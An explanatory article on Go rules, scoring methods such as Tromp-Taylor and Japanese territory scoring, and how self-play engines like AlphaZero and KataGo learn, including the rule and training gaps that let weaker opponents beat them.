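# Blind spots in Go engines: how scoring rules and gaps in training make them beatable

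## How a game of Go ends and how a Go engine learns

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Each tries to control more of the board than the other. For decades computers played it badly, but in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol, and a year later it beat Ke Jie, then first in the world rankings. The best Go programs (players call them engines) are now stronger than any human, but they can still lose to far weaker opponents who steer the game into a position the engine misjudges.

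Some of these losses come from the scoring rules. Human players agree at the end which stones count, while a program usually applies a formula, so a pass that is safe between people can lose the game between programs. Other losses come from training. An engine learns from games against itself, and some kinds of position hardly ever occur in those games. Understanding any such loss therefore requires knowing which rules were used to train and test the engine, and which positions were missing from its training.

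### Stones, capture and living groups

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in the corner (American Go Association [AGA], 1991). Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes its stones off the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

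A teaching note, the University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, has an example on a board of only six points:

```
2   W  B  .
1   .  B  .
    a  b  c
```

White's stone at a2 has a single liberty, a1, so it is in atari. White cannot rescue it by playing a1, because the two white stones would then have no liberties, and most rule sets forbid this as suicide. The stone is dead, meaning that it is still on the board but cannot avoid capture.

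A group lives if it has two eyes, which are empty points, or small clusters of them, that the group encloses. For example, black stones at b1, d1, a2, b2, c2 and d2 in the corner of a larger board enclose a1 and c1. White would have to fill both points to capture the group, but playing at either one first would be suicide. Programmers call such a group pass-alive because it would stay safe even if Black passed for ever.

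The official Japanese definition is wider. Under *The Japanese Rules*, the 1989 code of Japan's professional association, the Nihon Ki-in, stones are alive if the opponent cannot capture them, or if capturing them would let their owner play a new stone that the opponent cannot capture. All other stones are dead. Some stones live without two eyes, in a standoff called seki. Suppose a black group and a white group, neither with an eye, share their last two liberties. Whoever fills one of them leaves their own group in atari and loses it, so neither player should fill either.

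If Black captures one white stone, and the capturing stone's only liberty is the point where the white stone stood, White could immediately capture the black stone, and the players could repeat this forever. The ko rule prevents this by requiring White to play elsewhere before recapturing.

Longer loops also exist, and the Alberta note gives an example on a board of four points. Black plays a2, White b2, Black a1, and White b1 captures both black stones. Black returns to a2, and White a1 captures that stone. Black could now capture all three white stones by playing a2 again, but that would leave a lone black stone at a2, the same position as after the first move. A superko rule forbids this because it bars any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Superko has several versions, and the British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* distinguishes those that compare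 only the stones from those that also consider whose turn it is. Japanese rules have no superko, and a game that repeats in this way can end without a result.

Writers on the rules call these repetitions cycles. In the literature on beating engines, a "cyclic" group is a connected group of stones that forms a closed loop around other stones. This use of the word has nothing to do with repeated positions, which the ko rules govern.

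### How people end and score a game

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row normally stop the game. The board usually still holds some dead stones at that point, because neither player needed to capture them. Under the AGA rules, the players then try to agree which stones are dead, meaning that they could not escape capture if the game went on. They remove those stones and count the score.

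If the players disagree about whether a group is dead, they resume play, and the opponent of whoever passed last moves first. A player who thinks the group is dead can then prove it by capturing the stones. If the players still cannot agree and both pass twice in succession, every stone left on the board counts as alive. The British Go Association's *Our Interpretation of AGA Rules* reserves this last rule for the abnormal case where the players disagree about a group but both refuse to play on.

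Japanese rules rely more on agreement between the players. Two passes stop the game, but it ends only when both players have confirmed which stones are alive and which points are territory. They then remove dead stones from the territory without playing any further moves. A player may ask to resume a stopped game, but the opponent then has the right to play first. In tournaments, a referee can settle disputes that the players cannot. Under the code, players should apply the rules "in a spirit of good sense and mutual trust", but a program needs more exact rules.

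There are two main ways to count the score. Under area scoring, a player's score is their stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. Under territory scoring, a player's score is the empty points they surround plus the stones they have captured, including the dead stones removed at the end. White also receives komi, a fixed number of points to make up for Black's first move. The AGA sets komi at 7½, and the half point prevents draws.

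If both players pass on the six-point board and count by area, the margin depends on whether they agree that the white stone is dead. If the stone stays, Black has two stones and surrounds c1 and c2, White has one stone, and a1 belongs to nobody because it touches both colours. Black wins by 3. If the players agree that the stone is dead, Black owns the whole board and wins by 6. Black could also have captured the stone by playing a1 before the end and still won by 6, because the extra move doesn't reduce Black's score under area scoring.

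Under territory scoring, capturing the dead stone loses Black a point if White passes. If the players agree that the stone is dead, Black has four empty points and one prisoner, which makes 5. If Black first captures it at a1 while White passes, Black has three empty points and one prisoner, which makes 4. Players using Japanese-style rules therefore have a good reason to leave dead stones where they are. The AGA rules remove this penalty by making a player who passes hand over a stone as a prisoner. In ordinary games the choice of scoring method matters little, and the British Go Association says the two results usually differ by no more than one point.

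Whether dead stones are removed before scoring matters much more. On the same small board, with area scoring and a komi of 4½ for White, Black wins by 1½ if the dead stone is removed and loses by 1½ if it stays. A person who passes as Black here expects to win. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short mechanical rule set popular with Go programmers, Black loses because every stone left on the board counts as alive. Some programs have ways to narrow this gap. KataGo, the open-source engine that the best-known attacks target, adds clean-up phases in which players can capture dead stones without losing points, but only when it scores by territory.

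### How an engine learns to play

Most strong engines today combine a neural network with a search. They follow the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

The network takes a board position *s* and produces two outputs:

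(**p**, *v*) = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*)

θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The policy **p** gives a probability for every possible move, which on a full-size board means 362 numbers, one for each of the 361 points and one for passing. The value *v* estimates the result as a number from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. AlphaZero's input for Go consists of the stones on the board over the last eight steps and the colour to play. The input doesn't specify how to score the game, so the network can only learn the rules that decided its training games, which for AlphaZero were the Tromp-Taylor rules.

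The search builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves with a high policy probability, a high average value so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the average value of every move that led there. The usual measure of how much an engine searched before a move is the number of visits, meaning positions examined in this way. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training. An engine with no search chooses its moves directly from the policy.

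Search can correct some errors in the network's initial evaluation of a position. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over many positions tends to cancel out the network's errors. That is plausible for scattered errors, but if the network gets a whole family of positions wrong in the same direction, the average over that family will be wrong too.

The training data come from self-play. The engine starts with random weights and plays both sides of a game, with a search before each move. The rules then give the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

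*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**<sup>T</sup> log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the value gets closer to the actual result. The second shrinks as the policy gets closer to **π**, the share of the search's visits that went to each move. The third keeps the weights small. Since the search tends to find better moves than the policy alone, the next games are slightly better, and the cycle of play and training continues. AlphaZero's training run for Go took 34 hours and 21 million games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the store of training games as a queue, with new games replacing old ones.

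The engine trains only on positions from its own games, so what it learns depends on how it already plays. If the policy gives some odd way of playing a tiny probability, neither side will try it, and no game results will correct any errors in the network's value estimates for the resulting positions. The clumsy games from early in training might have contained such positions, but those games are no longer in the queue.

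Developers know about the problem and add some randomness. In training, AlphaZero adds noise to the policy at the start of each search and picks moves in proportion to their visits, whereas in a match it plays the most visited one. If a search gives 500 of its 800 visits to one move, AlphaZero plays that move in training about five times in eight. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning in games, treats such exploration as a condition for stable self-play. Still, this exploration mostly produces small departures from the engine's normal game. Every AlphaZero game starts from the empty board, and in the version that *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) examined, the engine varied its moves only in the first part of a game, which limited the late positions it explored.

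Search can narrow the training data further. *Search-contempt* (2025) gives an example from chess with three consecutive positions, the second of which the network badly misjudges. The ordinary search avoids that position, so positions like it drop out of self-play and the next round of training cannot fix the mistake. The example comes from a single game and doesn't show how often this happens.

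In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that ordinary self-play leaves some mistakes uncorrected. They gave each position a "regret" score, which is the squared gap between the search's estimate and the final result, averaged from that position to the end of the game. Most scores were close to zero, and high scores were rare. They then continued training an engine that was already strong on the 9 by 9 board, starting many of its games from high-regret positions. Its win rate against KataGo rose from 69.3% to 78.2%, while the same amount of further training by the standard method brought no improvement. However, the method can only identify positions that a game or a search has already reached.

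A toy experiment shows how badly a program can play positions missing from its training. *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (2022) tested a small AlphaZero-style program trained on a board with a blocking brick in one fixed place. Against a perfect opponent, it won all 100 games with the layout it knew and lost all 100 with another. Raising its search from 100 to 1,000 simulations changed neither result, although in a separate set of 490 games the same increase raised its win rate from 28.4% to 74.3%. Training with the brick in two or three different places produced perfect play on both layouts. Go is so much larger than tic-tac-toe that nobody can list every kind of position to train on. Tsai and colleagues note that KataGo's training varies its starting positions, either by having the policy play some random opening moves or by slightly altering positions from earlier self-play games. Both kinds of start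 stay fairly close to the engine's usual games.

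## Rules written for programs, 1976 to 2018

People can agree on which stones are dead, but a program that trains an engine by self-play has to score millions of games without human help. If it relied on the engine's own evaluation, the engine would learn from its own scoring mistakes, because an engine that starts from random weights cannot yet tell dead stones from living ones. In a match between two different programs, each would gain by claiming that its own stones were alive.

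Müller pointed out in *Playing it Safe* that a program cannot in general prove stones safe by examining only the current position, and has to search through possible continuations. Instead of relying on players to agree which stones are dead, some programmers have therefore written exact tests that prove certain stones safe. Others have adopted rules that count every stone left on the board as alive, so players have to capture any dead stones they want removed.

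### Benson's test for pass-alive groups

In 1976 David Benson published a method for finding pass-alive groups. Niu and Müller, in *An Improved Safety Solver for Computer Go*, call it the first exact algorithm for the safety of stones. For Black's stones it works as follows:

1. List every black group.
2. List every region that black stones enclose. A region is a connected set of points without black stones, so it can contain white stones as well as empty points.
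3. Call a region vital to a group if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that group.
4. Strike out every group that has fewer than two vital regions on the list.
5. Strike out every region that touches a struck-out group.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until nothing changes. The groups still on the list are pass-alive.

The corner group from the previous section passes this test:

```
2   B  B  B  B
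1   .  B  .  B
    a  b  c  d
```

All six stones form one group, and the points a1 and c1 are both vital to it. Now put a white stone at b2 instead of the black one:

```
2   B  W  B  B
1   .  B  .  B
    a  b  c  d
```

Black now has three separate groups. The stone at a2 has only one vital region, a1, and the three stones on the right have only c1, so step 4 strikes out both groups. The stone at b1 survives this round because it touches both regions. Step 5 then removes a1 and c1, since each touches a struck-out group, and the next round strikes out b1 as well. On a real board, White could play a3 and then a1, capturing a2, and finally c1, capturing b1.

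The test works because White cannot completely fill a vital region. The last empty point there is still a liberty of the black group. Filling it would be suicide, because White's stones would have no liberties left and the move would capture nothing, as the black group has another liberty in its second vital region.

This argument fails if the rules allow suicide. White could then fill a region, lose all the stones in it and start again in a space that might now include empty points not adjacent to the black group. White could leave one of those points open and fill all the group's liberties in that region. According to the rules page of KataGo, which supports suicide as an option, Benson's method needs a slight adjustment when suicide is allowed.

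The same page defines a region enclosed by Black as pass-alive territory if every black group on its border is pass-alive and at most one point in the region is not next to such a group. White cannot make two eyes there, because each eye would need a point with no pass-alive black stone beside it. If Black plays on the one point not next to a pass-alive group, the region may no longer qualify, because that lone stone is not pass-alive. KataGo's developer accepted this minor flaw to keep the definition simple.

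Benson's test never classifies an unsafe group as safe, but it leaves most of an ordinary board undecided. Niu and Müller ran it on the final positions of 31 full-size games between amateurs. It proved 1,886 of the 11,191 points safe, or 16.9%, and only 9.2% of the groups. People stop playing once they can answer any attack, without making their groups safe against an opponent who plays any number of moves in a row. Niu and Müller's own program allowed the defender to reply to each attacking move, and searched for those replies. It proved 51.3% of the points safe.

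Programmers nevertheless used such proofs during play. Raiko (2005), in *Benson's algorithm*, used the test to keep his program from wasting moves in areas already safe, though he warned that a game might end before the test could prove any stones safe. GNU Go, a free program, used a different but equivalent test. Farnebäck (2004), in *Re*, a message to its developers' mailing list, added that the program could also identify unconditionally dead stones and unconditional territory.

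Benson also proposed a scoring rule based on his test. As paraphrased in a 2021 forum post, *benson rules*, every group without two pass-alive eyes at the end of the game is dead and becomes the opponent's prisoners. A program could apply this rule without the players agreeing on which groups are dead, but it would change the game. As the post notes, stones in a seki would count as prisoners, even though neither side could profitably attack them. Players would also have to make many moves to secure groups that both already considered alive. Benson counted by territory, so each of those moves could lose a point.

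### The Tromp-Taylor rules

John Tromp and Bill Taylor put their rules into their present form in 1996. Tromp and Taylor, in *The game of Go*, started from the rules of New Zealand, which also count by area, and reworded them to be as short as possible. In other words than theirs, the ten rules are:

1. Black and White play on a grid of 19 by 19 points.
2. Each point is black, white or empty.
3. A point reaches another colour if a path leads from it to a point of that colour, and every point on the way has the same colour as the starting point. Paths run along the lines, never diagonally.
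4. Clearing a colour means emptying all points of that colour that do not reach an empty point.
5. The grid starts empty. The players take turns, and Black begins.
6. On each turn, a player either passes or makes a move that does not recreate any earlier arrangement of colours on the grid.
7. To make a move, a player gives an empty point their own colour, then clears the opponent's colour, then clears their own.
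8. Two passes in a row end the game.
9. A player scores one point for every point of their own colour, and one for every empty point that reaches their colour and not the opponent's.
10. The higher score wins, and equal scores are a tie.

Komi, handicaps and smaller boards are optional additions. The list contains nothing about dead stones, eyes or seki. A program can work out both captures and the final score just by following paths of connected points, so it needs no judgement about the position.

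Rule 7 covers capture and suicide with the same operation, clearing. If the new stone takes the last liberty of an enemy group, clearing the opponent's colour removes that group. If the stone captures nothing and leaves its own group without liberties, clearing the player's own colour removes that group. Rule 6 forbids the suicide of a single stone because it would leave the board unchanged, but a player may give up two or more stones in this way. According to teaching notes from the University of Alberta, most programs that use these rules forbid all suicide.

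Every remaining stone can be counted as alive under area scoring because players can capture dead stones without losing points. In *Good territory scoring rules for training computers?*, KataGo's developer David Wu (lightvector) called this the critical factor in training. As far as he knew, every major attempt to train a neural network for Go had used area scoring. He also recalled that Deep Zen, a Japanese engine, had trouble in several close games under Japanese rules because its value network had learned only from area scoring.

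Tromp and Taylor didn't expect people to capture every dead stone. Taylor described the ten rules as what a computer or a game theorist needs to know, and put practical matters for human players into separate comments. One comment lets players end the game after two passes by agreeing on which stones to remove. If they cannot agree, play continues until there have been four passes in a row. A program that uses only the ten rules cannot remove dead stones after two passes, because the second pass ends the game. The British Go Association notes that few people play by these rules in any form.

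### Two versions of superko

Rule 6 is positional superko, which forbids repeating a board position regardless of whose turn is next. Situational superko is slightly weaker because it forbids a repetition only if the same player is also to move.

Positional and situational superko agree when a position repeats after an even number of turns, because the same player is then to move. Both forbid an immediate recapture in a ko, which restores the board after two turns, and the loop on the four-point board in the previous section, which takes six. After an odd number of turns, the other player is to move, so positional superko forbids the repetition but situational superko may allow it. The simplest case is the suicide of a single stone, which restores the board after one turn. Situational superko on its own would let a player effectively pass by making this move.

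Tromp and Taylor preferred positional superko because it is simpler and the choice of version matters only in extremely rare cases. That was reasonable for ordinary games, but an attack on KataGo later exploited superko.

The name of a rule set doesn't always identify the version in use. According to KataGo's rules page, the written Chinese rules appear to require positional superko, but Chinese tournaments normally use the basic ko rule, and many also ban one particular longer cycle. The Online Go Server, a website for playing Go, uses positional superko in its Chinese rules. A report of a test "under Chinese rules" is therefore ambiguous unless it also specifies the ko rule.

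### One game under several scoring rules

On a 9 by 9 board, Black has filled the fifth column and White the sixth. Komi is 6½, and neither player has captured anything. Black passes. White puts a stone on Black's side of the board, Black passes again, and White passes to end the game:

```
.  .  .  .  B  W  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  B  W  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  B  W  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  B  W  .  .  .
.  .  W  .  B  W  .  .  .
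.  .  .  .  B  W  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  B  W  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  B  W  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  B  W  .  .  .
```

A strong White player might try to build a living group in so much space, but in this example both players consider the lone stone dead.

If they remove it and count by area, Black has 45 points (9 stones and 36 empty points) and White has 42½ (9 stones, 27 empty points and 6½ points of komi). Black wins by 2½, as it would have without White's extra stone, so Black was right to ignore that stone.

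Under the Tromp-Taylor rules the stone stays. The 35 empty points on Black's side are connected and reach both the black wall and the white stone, so they count for neither player. Black scores only the 9 stones of the wall. White scores 10 stones, 27 empty points and komi, for a total of 43½, and wins by 34½. Black's first pass did no harm, because White could not win by passing in reply, but the second pass lost the game. Black should have captured the stone by playing on the four points around it, and would still have won by 2½ if White had passed each time. Under these rules, a player should pass only if the score would be acceptable with every stone left where it is.

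Tromp and Taylor's optional shortcut would also have saved Black. If White had refused to remove the stone after the two passes, Black could have played on and captured it. Black's loss therefore depends on the game ending immediately as well as on the counting method.

KataGo's modified Tromp-Taylor rules remove enemy stones from pass-alive territory, but they make no difference here. Black's wall is one group with a region on either side. Neither region is vital to the wall, because both contain empty points that it doesn't touch. If Black kept passing, White could fill the nine points of the fourth column and capture the entire wall. The wall is therefore not pass-alive, so the space behind it is not pass-alive territory and the white stone remains. An exact test helps only if the players have made their groups much safer than people normally do.

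Programmers could not simply tell engines to capture everything under Japanese-style rules as well, because under territory scoring a player can lose points by filling its own territory to capture stones. If the players agree to remove White's stone, Black has 36 empty points and one prisoner, for a total of 37, and White has 33½ from 27 points and komi. Black wins by 3½, a point more than under area scoring, because White has played a stone inside Black's territory and Black has not played one in reply. But if Black has to capture the stone with four moves while White passes, Black fills four points of territory and loses by ½, with 32 empty points and one prisoner. The AGA's rule that a player must hand over a stone for each pass would give Black those four points back.

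| Scoring method | Black | White | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area, stone removed by agreement | 45 | 42½ | Black by 2½ |
| Tromp-Taylor, stone left on the board | 9 | 43½ | White by 34½ |
| Modified Tromp-Taylor, stone left on the board | 9 | 43½ | White by 34½ |
| Tromp-Taylor, Black captures the stone first | 45 | 42½ | Black by 2½ |
| Territory, stone removed by agreement | 37 | 33½ | Black by 3½ |
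| Territory, Black captures the stone while White passes | 33 | 33½ | White by ½ |

### AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017 shortly before AlphaZero, was its first Go engine to learn entirely from self-play. DeepMind used Tromp-Taylor scoring for the training games and for any finished games that the engine reached in its search. The developers chose it because they considered Chinese, Japanese and Korean scoring not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, but they scored all tournament and evaluation games by Chinese rules.

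So the engine trained under Tromp-Taylor rules and competed under Chinese rules. Both count by area, but Chinese rules let players remove dead stones before counting. The mismatch was fairly harmless, because an engine that has learned to capture dead stones before it passes can do the same under Chinese rules without losing points. The opposite change is much more dangerous. An engine that has learned to leave dead stones for later removal can pass in a position like the one above, and under Tromp-Taylor rules it will lose.

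Some of AlphaGo Zero's training games gave it no practice in the final clean-up. A game ended after two passes or 722 moves, but the engine could also resign if its estimated chance of winning fell low enough. DeepMind switched resignation off in 10% of the games to check how often the engine gave up a game it could have won. Each round of self-play had 25,000 games, so about 2,500 were certain to continue to a scored ending. In the rest, a clearly losing side could resign before either player had to decide which dead stones to capture.

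Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero that the Belgian programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started in 2017, kept Tromp-Taylor scoring for its training games. In ordinary play, whenever the engine was about to pass, the program counted the board with all dead stones left on it and looked for another move if the pass would lose. In the 9 by 9 game above, this check would have allowed Black's first pass and flagged the second as a loss.

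According to a comment in Leela Zero's source code, the check was useful because a network trained on human games would probably pass as soon as the game looked finished, since the people in those games had removed their dead stones by agreement. A network trained by self-play under Tromp-Taylor rules could learn that such a pass loses, so the program had an option to switch the check off during training. The check made the engine capture only as many dead stones as it needed to win. If a human opponent or a Go server required it to capture them all, a separate mode made it avoid passing.

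## KataGo learns many sets of rules at once, 2019 to 2022

AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero each learned Go under a single scoring rule. David Wu, a programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, built KataGo to play under many scoring rules. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) pointed out that almost all the major reproductions of AlphaZero hard-coded the rules and board size, whereas a single KataGo network could handle all the variations in rules and board size it was trained on.

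KataGo follows AlphaZero's general design but needs much less computation to train. In its main run of 2019, it overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of the computation. All the games in that run used area scoring. According to KataGo's training history, the next run, from December 2019 to June 2020, added Japanese rules. A public run, to which anyone can contribute computing time, has continued the training from there.

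### Rules drawn at random

The training program draws a set of rules for each self-play game. After the addition of Japanese rules, it chose from these options:

| Option | Choices |
|---|---|
| Scoring | Area or territory |
| Ko | Basic ko rule, positional superko or situational superko |
| Suicide | Legal for two or more stones, or never legal |
| Tax | None; no points for empty points in a seki; or that plus a charge of two points for each living group |
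| Button | Not in use, or half a point for the first player to pass |
| Komi | A random number, usually close to 7 |

Scoring, ko, tax and suicide alone give 36 combinations. Wu listed them in iopq's forum thread *The most convenient computer territory scoring rules* when he began testing them. He had not planned to include the button because no commonly used rule set had one. He added it later, though according to KataGo's rules page it cannot be used with territory scoring.

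In the 2019 run, positional and situational superko were equally likely, and so were the two suicide rules. Komi came from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, rounded to a whole or half point. In 5% of cases the standard deviation was 10, so that training included some very unusual values. Board sizes ranged from 9 by 9 to 19 by 19, with 37.5% of games on the full 19 by 19 board at first and half after two days.

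The network receives the current rules as part of its input. In the 2019 version, two numbers encoded the ko rule, one encoded the suicide rule, and one gave the komi divided by 15. Later networks also receive the scoring, tax and button settings. This lets KataGo learn to treat the same stones differently under different rules, which AlphaZero could not do. In the 9 by 9 game of the previous section, it could learn to capture the dead white stone under area scoring and leave it on the board under territory scoring. The network still has to learn the effect of each setting from its games.

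Wu trained KataGo with random rules so that amateurs could analyse their own games with it, including games with handicaps, unusual komi and bad moves by both sides. He didn't expect the random rules to make it much stronger.

### The modified Tromp-Taylor rules

KataGo's Tromp-Taylor rules combine area scoring with positional superko, allow the suicide of two or more stones, and use neither tax nor button. The modified version adds a setting named SelfPlayOpts, which the rules page of KataGo defines as two changes:

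1. The game ends immediately if, at the end of a turn, every point on the board belongs to a pass-alive group or to pass-alive territory. KataGo then scores the board as if both players had passed.
2. Before counting, KataGo removes all stones that lie inside the opponent's pass-alive territory.

Otherwise the Tromp-Taylor rules apply unchanged. The second change matters in a position like this one, in the corner of a larger board:

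```
2   B  B  B  B  B
1   W  .  B  .  B
    a  b  c  d  e
```

Black's stones form one group with two vital regions, a1 with b1 and d1 alone, so the group is pass-alive. Both a1 and b1 touch the group, which makes them pass-alive territory. Under the original Tromp-Taylor rules, White would score a point for the stone at a1, and neither player would score b1 because it touches both colours. Under the modified rules, KataGo removes the stone and gives both points to Black. Black could get the same two points by playing at b1 to capture the stone, so the change only saves a move.

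SelfPlayOpts is meant to finish training games sooner. According to the rules page, it could change correct play only in extremely contrived situations, such as those with a carefully constructed superko history.

The 2019 training shortened the endings in two other ways. The program added a tiny bonus for passing whenever a pass and further play would lead to the same score, and it prohibited moves in pass-alive territory after a certain number of consecutive passes.

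Unlike AlphaGo Zero, KataGo never resigned in its training games, so every game reached a scored ending. But Wu gave less weight to games that were already decided. Once the losing side's estimated chance of winning had stayed below 5% for five turns, the program searched less before each move and recorded fewer positions for training. It kept 28% of positions on average when the estimated chance was 1%, and 10% when it was zero. In these positions, the winner often has to choose between passing and capturing dead stones. KataGo played such endings in every game, but its training data contained fewer of them than of contested positions. Wu's published experiments did not test whether this affected its passing.

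### Territory scoring without agreement

Territory scoring needed a different solution, because players lose points under it when they capture dead stones. Wu, who posts on Go forums as lightvector, wanted rules that decided everything through ordinary alternating turns. He explained in *KataGo planned rules* that he had ruled out hypothetical play and any return to an earlier position, both of which would have complicated self-play.

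His solution adds two clean-up phases to the end of the game. They work as follows:

1. Two passes in a row end the main phase. The board stays as it is, and the opponent of whoever moved last has the first turn.
2. In the first clean-up phase only the ko rule changes. A stone that has just captured in a ko receives a mark, and the opponent must spend a turn removing the mark before recapturing. This imitates the Japanese principle that threats elsewhere on the board cannot rescue a dead group.
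3. Two more passes end the first clean-up phase and clear all the marks.
4. In the second clean-up phase the same ko rule applies, and each player also receives one point for every move. That point pays for the territory a player fills while capturing dead stones.
5. Two more passes end the game, and KataGo counts the score.

With no tax, a player's score is the empty points that only their colour surrounds, plus captured stones, plus one point for each move in the second clean-up phase. White adds komi. A player loses a point for each stone added in the second clean-up phase that ends up outside a clearly living area. Without this deduction, a player could gain points by filling neutral points in that phase.

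In the 9 by 9 game, for example, Black has a wall in the fifth column, White has a wall in the sixth, and a dead white stone stands on Black's side. If both players pass in the main phase and the first clean-up phase, Black can capture the stone with four moves in the second clean-up phase while White passes each time. Black then has 32 empty points, one prisoner and four points for the four moves, which makes 37. White has 27 points of territory and 6½ of komi, which makes 33½. Black wins by 3½, the same margin as if the players had agreed to remove the stone.

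With area scoring, White can therefore answer an early pass by Black with another pass and win immediately by 34½ points. With territory scoring, White's pass only starts the clean-up, when Black can still capture the stone without losing points. Black should pass in the main phase, because capturing the stone then would lose the game, but must capture it before the second clean-up phase ends. Otherwise, the stone would keep all of Black's side from counting as territory, leaving Black with no points and White with 33½.

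Wu used two phases because a combined one would have created an artificial fight over who passes first. Suppose the new ko rule means that Black now needs a protective move. In a combined phase, Black could make that move and get a compensating point, but only if Black had the first turn. The player who passes second in the main phase does not get that turn, so both players might use up ko threats just to avoid passing second. With separate phases, players make such moves before any compensation begins.

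The method does not reproduce Japanese rules in every case. In test runs in 2019, the network learned the basics, but lightvector (2019), in *KataGo planned rules*, reported trouble with the rule that territory in a seki does not count. He had "absolutely no confidence" that the network would see another rare shape often enough to learn its score, and compared this to any other rare blind spot.

At the start of 2021, Wu corrected the clean-up rules because they gave the wrong result for a shape called double ko death. Users needed a newer network as well as the new version of the program, because older networks had trained on games scored under the old rule and might still misjudge the shape.

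### The share of each rule set in training

Neither the paper nor the rules page gives the share of games under each set of rules. The best available figure is an estimate Wu gave privately to Wang, Gleave and colleagues, who reported it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). He told them that the modified Tromp-Taylor rules made up "a few %" of the training data, or 10% or even 20% if one includes rule sets that differ only in details such as ko and suicide. Wang and colleagues describe the modified Tromp-Taylor rules as at least as common in training as any other single configuration.

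The share had been much larger in 2019, when only the superko and suicide rules varied. About a quarter of the games in that run used exactly the modified Tromp-Taylor rules, apart from komi and board size, and the rest used close variants. The share fell because Wu added more rule options.

A few percent can still mean many games. Even the 2019 run had 4.2 million games, and 3% of that would be 126,000. Many other games also used area scoring, and so taught the network to capture dead stones before the end.

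But in some training games an early pass was correct. Territory scoring favours passing when only dead stones remain to be captured. The button also rewards an early pass, because the first player to pass gets half a point and that pass doesn't count towards the two that end the game. One network had to learn when to pass under each set of rules, with a few input numbers indicating which rules applied. Wu's percentages show that the modified Tromp-Taylor rules were a regular part of the training, but not how often those games reached a position where a natural-looking pass would lose.

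### Settings for people, analysis and engine matches

KataGo has some optional features for games against people. One is friendlyPassOk, a setting that makes the engine more likely to pass when simple tests suggest that the game is nearly over. Another uses an extra output of the network, which predicts who will own each point at the end of the game. If a white stone stands on a point that Black is predicted to own, the program can propose the stone as dead when players on a Go server have to agree on which stones are dead.

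Wu originally added the ownership output to speed up learning. The game's result alone doesn't show a network which part of the board decided the game, whereas ownership shows where its prediction was wrong. In his tests, a version without the ownership and score outputs needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. Wang and colleagues note that KataGo does not use the ownership prediction to choose its moves. The prediction is also for a game played to a proper finish, so it can correctly give Black the point under a dead white stone even when an immediate pass would leave the stone on the board and lose the game.

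Against a person, KataGo should play under the rules the players have agreed on, and friendlyPassOk can be on because both sides will remove the dead stones before counting. In a mechanically scored match between engines, the setting should be off. KataGo's command for playing matches between its own networks does not support these human-style features. They are part of the mode that communicates with other programs through the Go Text Protocol, which is usually used to connect engines to servers and graphical boards.

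People who use KataGo for analysis mostly want it to evaluate positions from an existing game, so it is important to enter that game's rules and komi. The default rules can mislead when they differ from the game's. A test log from KataGo 1.12.3 shows the engine starting with Tromp-Taylor rules unless the connected program overrides them. In the Online Go Server forum thread *Bug in KataGo 9x9*, one reply attributed the supposed bug to mismatched rules.

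### Gaps that people patched by hand

Training under random rules did not help with positions that were rare in self-play or hard for the network to evaluate. Wang and colleagues list several such weaknesses in Go engines, drawing largely on discussions with Wu. KataGo already had remedies for most of them.

Ladders are the simplest case. A ladder begins when one player puts a group in atari. The defender extends, the attacker gives atari again, and the pattern moves one step diagonally across the board. It ends when the defender runs into the edge or enemy stones and dies, or reaches friendly stones and escapes, often leaving the attacker's stones badly weakened. Neither side has much choice of moves, but the sequence can last dozens of turns and depend on a single stone in the opposite corner. Beginners learn to read ladders early, yet engines sometimes got them wrong even when searching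 thousands of positions per move. Wu wrote a separate routine that works out ladders and marks in the network's input which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder and which moves would catch them.

Engines also occasionally misjudged very large groups that were about to be captured, in slightly unusual positions that an intermediate player would judge correctly. KataGo's input therefore marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties. This reduced the problem, but KataGo could still misjudge large groups that form a loop. Without these hand-made inputs or the two measures that shortened the endings, KataGo needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength.

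Some opening sequences needed extra training data. The Flying Dagger, a corner opening named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, has extremely complicated variations in which a player must find several unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Wu added many of these variations to KataGo's training. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks for which human games and other outside sources supplied 5% to 10% of the starting positions or "hints". A hint makes the search examine an unexpected move more deeply. KataGo then plays the game out itself, so it learns from the result instead of copying the human move. Even after this training, the networks might not fully understand the opening, according to the page.

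Outside positions made little difference to KataGo's overall rating. Wu introduced them in the last 40 days of the 2020 run, and the training history describes the results as mixed. The largest network was rated 1687 after 117 days and 1690 after 145, before a change in the learning rate improved it greatly. But these ratings come mainly from games between KataGo networks. If both players usually avoid a type of position, learning to play it well will hardly affect their results, and a serious weakness there can remain hidden.

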